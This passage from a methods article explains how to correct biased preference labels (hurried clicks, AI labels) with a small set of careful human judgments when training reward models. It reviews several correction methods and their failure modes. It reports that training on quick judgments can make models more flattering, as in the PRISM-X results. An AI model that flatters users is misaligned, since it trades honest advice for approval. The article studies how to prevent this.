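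Xia and colleagues also faced a mismatch between the two kinds of data. The trusted pairs came from existing data sets, while the AI-labelled ones came from the model they were about to train, so they gave more weight to trusted pairs that resembled the model's own answers. On summaries, this weighting added only 0.6 points, again within the margin of error. The café sessions avoid this mismatch because they use the same two answers as the clicks, but a developer who reuses an old in-depth study of another chatbot would face it.

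A second method in the same paper was less reliable. It estimates how often the new model's answers would beat the old model's, then corrects that estimate. On summaries with 30 percent trusted labels, it won 63.5 percent of comparisons according to the outside judge, compared with 68.8 percent for the uncorrected version. A variant that uses the trusted labels a second time did much better, but the term this adds also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the starting model, so some of the improvement may not come from correcting bias.

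### Human labels for images

Pham and colleagues did use human labels in their image experiments. They took 5,000 pairs of AI-generated images from each of two collections. In each set, they kept people's choices for 1,250 pairs and used an AI model that can read images to label the other 3,750. In the first collection, Pick-a-Pic, the AI's labels matched people's choices 83 percent of the time. The AI's labels tended to favor a consistent style, while people cared more about whether the picture looked like a photograph.

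These are the scores on PickScore, an automatic measure of image preference, for two image generators trained on Pick-a-Pic:

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

For the smaller generator, mixing in the AI labels gave slightly worse results than leaving them out. With the correction, both generators did as well as they did when trained on four times as many human labels. On the second collection, where the AI agreed with people 93 percent of the time, the correction raised the scores by only 0.02 and 0.03, which could be chance. A small effect makes sense there because there was less bias to remove.

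About 20 people then compared roughly 800 pairs of images without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred the corrected model to the mixed one 57 percent of the time for visual quality and 54 percent overall. They slightly preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one (54 percent overall). The correction helped, but it didn't fully replace the missing human labels. These human comparisons seem more reliable than the PickScore results, because PickScore had also helped to select the training pairs.

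Pham and colleagues also found a case where the correction did little. In self-training, the image generator being trained supplies the missing labels, and it has already learned from the human-labelled pairs. It therefore tends to agree with people on those pairs, so the measured difference shrinks towards zero even if the generator is still wrong on other pairs. In their test, the correction improved the self-trained model's score by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 when a separate AI model did the labelling. A developer should therefore keep the subset's careful labels away from whatever labels the rest of the data.

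### Leaving some of the bias in

With the best weight, the unbiased correction still can't be more precise than the careful labels allow, however many cheap ones there are. Frankel and colleagues get past this limit by giving up the requirement of zero bias. Their method, ABC-Align, applies only a fraction $a$ of the correction and leaves the rest of the bias in place. The best fraction is

$$a = \frac{\text{bias}^2}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance of the fully corrected estimate}}$$

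if the cheap labels are so plentiful that they add no sampling error. In the first version of the café example, the bias is 11 points and the standard error with the best weight is 1.7, so $a$ is 0.98 and the developer should correct almost everything. If the clicks were only 1 point off, $a$ would be 0.26, and the typical error would fall from 1.7 points to about 1.

But the developer doesn't know the bias in advance and has to estimate it from the same 300 sessions, which can't reliably distinguish a 1-point bias from a 3-point one. If the bias is 3 points and the developer applies a quarter of the correction, more than 2 points remain. ABC-Align keeps re-estimating the best mix during training, so its value depends on how well the re-estimation works in practice.

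Frankel and colleagues tested it on a reward model with 5 percent trusted labels, taking the rest from four AI labellers of different quality. The entries are the percentage of new pairs on which each reward model picked the preferred answer:

| AI labeller's agreement with the trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Plain mixing | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 percent | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
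| 74 percent | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| 66 percent | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| 50 percent | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

Plain mixing improved results when the AI labels were good and worsened them when the labels were poor. The unbiased correction never did worse than using the trusted labels alone. ABC-Align did best in every row, but two of its results are odd. It did better with the second-best labeller than with the best. It also gained 5 points from a labeller with random settings, which agreed with the trusted labels no more often than a coin flip would. Such labels contain almost no information about preferences, so some of the gain probably comes from another effect of the training method or from chance.

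In another test, Frankel and colleagues trained a language model directly on preference pairs, after reversing 10 percent of the untrusted labels at random. With 5 percent trusted labels, ABC-Align reached 72 percent accuracy, compared with 69 for the unbiased correction, 67 for plain mixing and 64 for the trusted labels alone. Because the reversals were random, these results are little evidence of how the methods would handle a consistent preference for flattery. The "human" labels came from UltraFeedback, and Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) mention in *CHARM* that language models annotated that collection. In a third test, on school mathematics, a program checked the answers, and ABC-Align again scored highest, by 1.5 to 2 points.

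### Letting the crowd correct the reward model

Zhu and colleagues reverse the roles and use a crowd as the trusted source. They noticed that reward models overrate some chatbots. One was a version of Google's small Gemma 2 model with extra preference training. Reward models sometimes scored it above much stronger models, but it did far less well in visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena.

Their method, CHARM, starts from the Arena's Elo ratings, which work as in chess. The difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

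$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\text{Elo}_B-\text{Elo}_A)/400}}$$

CHARM then finds one number to subtract from all the overrated chatbot's scores so that its average win rate according to the reward model matches its win rate from the votes. Zhu and colleagues used the new scores to pick a winner for each of about 20,000 pairs of answers, then trained the reward model further on the results.

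The most biased of the five reward models tested gained 1.6 points overall on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can judge content regardless of style, and 5.2 points on its chat questions. The least biased lost 0.3 points overall. Retraining on the uncorrected winners changed little, so the gains seem to come from the correction.

CHARM needs no new votes, but it corrects only an average. The adjustment lowers a good answer from the overrated chatbot as much as a bad one. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning answers as in losing ones, and afterwards only 0.6 times as often. The Elo ratings can't show whether people actually dislike emojis. Using a separate adjustment for each kind of question, such as mathematics or creative writing, added another 0.9 points on RM-Bench.

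The more serious problem for the café is that Arena votes are also quick choices by self-selected visitors. If those visitors prefer flattering answers, CHARM will train the reward model to favor them equally. A developer could instead use the same method with in-depth results as the reference. In the café example, a reward model fitted to the clicks would have to score the candid answer 0.44 points higher to raise its predicted share from 48 to 59 percent.

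### Careful checks as a guide for cheap labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used careful human labels to steer AI labelling on a very large scale. People checked a small set of pairs under strict rules. The researchers tested a reward model trained on AI labels against this set, then looked for new pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. AI models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. AI models and reward models then filtered tens of millions more without human help, leaving 26 million out of 40 million.

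An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the corrected data beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks. More data alone would not have achieved this, since adding 12 million unfiltered pairs in an earlier experiment did not improve on the starting model.

One of their smaller experiments bears directly on how careful human labels need to be. The same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help:

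| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also strict rules and tools such as search engines | 74.2 |

The gain from quick human checks could be due to chance, since the three sets differed in quality by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them. The gain from the full procedure is too large to explain that way. In this case, looking things up produced several times the gain of simply choosing between two answers. But these annotators were mostly checking whether an answer was correct, which isn't the same as forming a considered view on a matter of taste. In the café example, such checks would catch the problem with the rent but wouldn't settle how gently to mention it.

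Skywork's procedure also has no correction term. In the automatic stage, it keeps many pairs because their labels agree with its models' predictions, so a bias that the models share with the labels remains in the data. The final experimental model's training data included discarded pairs with the winner and loser swapped. Adding them raised the model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6, but the swap may have reversed some honest minority opinions.

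### From AI labels to hurried people

None of these preference-training experiments compares a person's quick choice with the same person's considered one, as the café sessions do. AI labels are easier to correct than quick human choices for two reasons. An AI model can label every pair that people have judged, at almost no cost, so each careful label has an AI label to compare it with. An AI model also tends to repeat the same mistakes, so a correction can be estimated from fairly few examples. Hurried people's mistakes vary from person to person and sometimes from day to day, so the best weight for their quick choices will often be lower than for AI labels.

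If a pilot suggests a weight closer to 0.27 than to 0.79, more clicks will add very little, and the money is better spent on sessions.

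## Testing the correction and recognising when it fails

The corrected café estimate of 59 percent depends on four assumptions, and its margin of error covers none of them.

| Assumption | What breaks it | How that shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sessions misclick in the same way as the rest of the crowd | Recruiting them elsewhere, or a low turnout among those invited | Their traits or their clicks differ from the crowd's | Draw them from the crowd at random, or reweight and report a range |
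| The careful answer is the one the developer wants | A leading supervisor, or a question about first reactions | The result changes with the design of the session | Choose the standard in advance and vary the sessions |
| People have a settled view | A question they have never had to consider | The same people answer differently in a second session | Improve the question, or decide the matter openly as policy |
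| Prompts and answers stay the same | Training, or users with new kinds of question | Fresh sessions give a different correction | Estimate a new correction |

### Sessions with the wrong people

Suppose the 300 people come from the lab's narrow pool near a university, and their careful answers average 65 percent for candour. If they never clicked in the ordinary setting, the developer's only available correction is the 17-point gap between their 65 percent and the crowd's 48. Adding it to the crowd's 48 just gives 65 percent again, which is 5 points too high. The 95 percent interval runs from about 60 to 70 percent, so it barely includes the true value of 60. Running 3,000 sessions with the same pool would narrow the interval to 63 to 67 percent, which excludes the true value.

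It helps a great deal if the lab participants click first. Say that in both groups a fifth of those who prefer candour on reflection click on flattery, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. Then 52 percent of the lab participants click on candour, and the developer could apply any of three numbers to the crowd:

| Number taken from the lab | Value | Result for the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Careful answers minus clicks | 13 points | 48 + 13 = 61 percent |
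| Share of flattery-clickers who choose candour on reflection | 27 percent | 48 + 0.27 × 52 = 62 percent |
| Share of candour-preferrers who click on flattery | 20 percent | 48 / 0.8 = 60 percent |

Only the misclick rate gives exactly the right answer, because in this example the two groups differ in taste but misclick equally often. The developer wouldn't know that, but all three results are much better than 65.

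Misclick rates can differ between groups too. In *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction*, Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart (2019) studied a trial that relied on self-reported sodium intake, and a separate study that had also tested urine. They show that the bias from borrowing a correction from another sample equals a trait's effect on the error times the difference in that trait between the samples. Suppose hurry lowers candour by 16 points among people under 40 and by 6 among older people. A crowd that is 60 percent under 40 then needs a correction of 12 points, but a lab pool that is 80 percent under 40 would produce a correction of 14. The extra 2 points are the 10-point difference between the age groups times the 20-percentage-point difference in age mix. Weighting the lab sessions to match the crowd's ages, as Ackerman and colleagues propose, removes this bias. In *Leveraging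 External Validation Data*, Ross, Cole and colleagues (2024) find the same problem with yes-or-no outcomes such as preterm birth.

Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, give conditions for applying results from one group to another. Researchers must have recorded every trait that both affects the result and differs between the groups. Every kind of person in the target population must have some chance of being in the study, and the measurement must work the same way in both settings. The university pool probably doesn't meet any of these conditions. Nobody recorded patience, a parent with two jobs had no chance of attending, and people may click differently with a supervisor nearby. Nutrition researchers often avoid the problem by re-measuring part of the main study's sample. The *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct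 for, measurement error* explains that a food questionnaire developed for one population can't readily be used in another that eats different foods.

Standard prediction-powered inference can fail badly when the available raters differ from the target group. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) tested it with differences in demographic traits, in the content rated and in who dropped out. They used three data sets: an artificial one, one based on PRISM with GPT-5's ratings in place of people's, and one with real human safety ratings. On average, the standard 95 percent intervals contained the true value at most 3 percent of the time. On the PRISM data, the estimates were typically off by only 1 point on a 100-point scale, but the intervals were so narrow that they still missed the true value.

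Their own method raised the figure to between 86 and 100 percent. It uses one model to predict ratings from the rater's traits, the content and an AI's guess at how such a person would rate it. A second model weights the available raters to resemble the target group. The method averages the predicted ratings for the target group, then adds the weighted average of the available raters' actual ratings minus their predicted ones. The remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so one good model can make up for a poor one.

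The correction still requires people with the same recorded traits to rate the same content alike, on average, whichever group they come from. Guerdan and colleagues created the differences between their groups mostly from recorded traits, so their method could correct for them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) had the same advantage in a test on US census data. It sampled the unlabelled group with women weighted four to one over men, and a version of the method that adjusted for this gave an interval that contained the true value.

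For the café, the developer can at least compare the lab participants' clicks with the crowd's. If the lab participants' clicks still average 52 percent after weighting, compared with 48 percent in the crowd, the weights don't account for some difference between the groups. Matching clicks would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that the correction is right.

### Considered and immediate judgments

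Even with the right 300 people, the correction treats any difference between a click and a careful answer as an error in the click. The arithmetic would work equally well if a developer corrected the careful answers to match the clicks, so using the careful answers as the standard needs a separate argument.

One argument for the considered answer is that people base it on better reasons. Gebreegziabher and colleagues summarise research in which quick judgments lean on cues such as fluency, while reflective ones can also take in outcomes, opportunity costs and longer-term goals. These are what matter when someone is about to quit a job. A hurried rater may overlook the rent even though they would agree with a careful rater that it is important. *Constructive Alignment* points out that people may also later regret what satisfied them at the time and approve of what felt like a sacrifice.

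The main objection is that reflection may create a preference instead of uncovering one. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses language models to guide people through reflective conversations, argues that people form preferences in new situations through reflection. It treats this as a reason to use reflection, and cites research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs made their statements of preference more stable. But if a session forms the preference, a different session might form a different one. People might prefer candour after an hour discussing the rent, but encouragement after an hour discussing the user's nerves.

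Developers also sometimes want to know people's first reactions. If the question is whether the candid answer stings, people can probably judge that better when they first read it than after an hour of discussion.

A later judgment isn't necessarily a better one, either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The 404 people in the analysis changed their answers to these pairs about 6 to 20 percent of the time, mostly when the choice involved many trade-offs. People who took longer were slightly less consistent. This may be because people take longer when they are unsure, but the result doesn't support the idea that extra time settles a view.

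About half of the participants were in groups that tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue, in which case a developer should prefer the earlier answers. Or people may have worked out what matters most to them, which would favour the later ones, and a developer can't tell which happened from the choices alone.

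A developer can test how much the session shapes the answer by opening a random half of the café sessions with the case for candour and the other half with the case for encouragement. If both halves end near 60 percent, the considered view is robust enough to use as a standard. If they end at 70 and 50, much of the correction comes from the session's design. The developer could also show people their click next to their careful answer and ask which one a model should learn from. For the café, the considered answer seems the better guide to whether to mention the rent, but first reactions still matter for the tone.

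Some people may have no stable judgment to calibrate to. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that training harder on such people's answers only fits the model more closely to measurement error. The average can hide this instability. If everyone chose at random each time, with a 60 percent chance of picking candour, two rounds of sessions would still both come to about 60 percent. The developer therefore has to run the repetition test on the sessions too, by inviting some people back after a few weeks. If their answers match little more often than they would by chance, setting a policy on candour would be more honest than presenting 59 percent as what people want.

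### After training changes the answers

The 300 sessions show how hurried people misjudge two particular answers, but training changes what the model writes. The trained model might mention the rent only in its last line, after three paragraphs of praise. Hurried readers may never get that far, and careful readers may like this answer less than either of the originals. We can't use the old 11-point correction to estimate how far apart the two groups' judgments will be.

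Reward models have the same problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting model's answers becomes less reliable as training moves the language model away from them. The paper proposes retraining the reward model periodically, giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current model is likely to write. This improved results on summaries and chatbot answers, but reweighting cannot supply judgments of answers that the starting model practically never wrote. The correction by Xia and colleagues also adjusts for differences between answers, but its theory assumes that the trusted and cheap labels cover the same mix of prompts, so it could fail if users start asking about other things.

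Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a way to test whether a correction learned on one model still works for another. They first use one model's answers to learn how to predict trusted scores from an AI judge's scores. For each new model, they obtain trusted scores for a small sample of answers and calculate the average difference between these and the predicted scores. If the difference is close to zero, they keep the correction. Otherwise, they estimate a new one or decline to report an absolute score for that model.

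A test of the correction used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five model setups. The correction learned on one setup worked for three others, but it overestimated the average score of a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31, and the check caught this. GPT-5 supplied the trusted scores, so the test doesn't show how well the check works when people supply them. A deliberately unhelpful setup is also easier for the check to catch than most.

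Drift after ordinary training is likely to be smaller. With 100 fresh café sessions, the difference between the old and new corrections would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the check would miss a 7-point drift about half the time. With 300 fresh sessions, it would miss a 5-point drift about half the time. The check can also miss errors that cancel out, for example if the old correction is now 10 points too high for younger people and 10 points too low for older ones.

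### A test plan

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgments, meaning judgments that played no part in training. For the café developer, a full test could go like this:

1. Set aside a fifth of the people and a fifth of the prompts before estimating the correction or training anything. Testing on each separately shows whether the reward model has picked up its raters' tastes or quirks of the prompts.
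2. Spend the same budget in three ways and train a model on each set of data. At the earlier prices, 12,000 dollars buys 1,395 clicks with 186 sessions, or 200 sessions alone, or 20,000 clicks alone. Train each model several times, since results vary by chance from run to run.
3. Have held-out people compare the three models' new answers in fresh in-depth sessions, without telling them which model wrote what. Ask for a quick click first, so that the same sessions also test the old correction.
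4. Report the results by group, and oversample small groups. One that makes up 5 percent of the population would otherwise supply only about 15 of 300 people, with a typical error of about 13 points.

The test can cost more than collecting the data. Detecting a 60–40 preference between two of the models takes about 263 judgments, which would cost nearly $16,000 if each session produced only one judgment. Asking each person about several prompts reduces the cost.

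Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran part of such a test. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the PRISM ratings in two ways, once on everyone's pooled ratings and once with an adjustment for each rater. Two years after the PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to compare these models with the original Llama model and a version that received information about the user in its instructions. Participants didn't know which model was which. Three of the four conversation topics came from the PRISM study, and the fourth, emotional wellbeing, was new.

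When people saw one answer from each model, they chose the individually adjusted model 31.8 percent of the time, the pooled one 28.5 percent, the original 22.0 percent and the instructed version 17.7 percent. They also preferred the fine-tuned models on the new topic. Most participants (92 percent) agreed that what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. But every judge had also supplied training data, so we can't tell from this study whether the models would suit new people.

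It also had no considered judgments to compare with the quick ones, which could have changed the conclusion. The fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, and this accounted for much of the pooled model's advantage. An AI grader also rated the models half a point more flattering on a ten-point scale after fine-tuning, and people gave flattering answers higher ratings even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. If a test relies on the same kind of judgment as the training, extra flattery will count as an improvement.

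AI can't yet replace the held-out people. When GPT-4o played the part of each participant, it ranked the four models in nearly the same overall order as people did. But even after reading a person's conversations, it identified that person's favourite only 40 percent of the time, while people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 percent of the time. A simulation like this may be good enough for a rough ranking, but it is a poor way to find out which people a model serves badly.

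There is less evidence on how to split the budget. Frankel and colleagues trained models on many fixed mixtures of trusted and cheap labels, including each kind alone. The best mixture used almost only cheap labels when the cheap labeller was unbiased, and both kinds when it was biased. But they compared different weightings of the same data, so the results don't show whether a developer with $12,000 should buy clicks, sessions or both.
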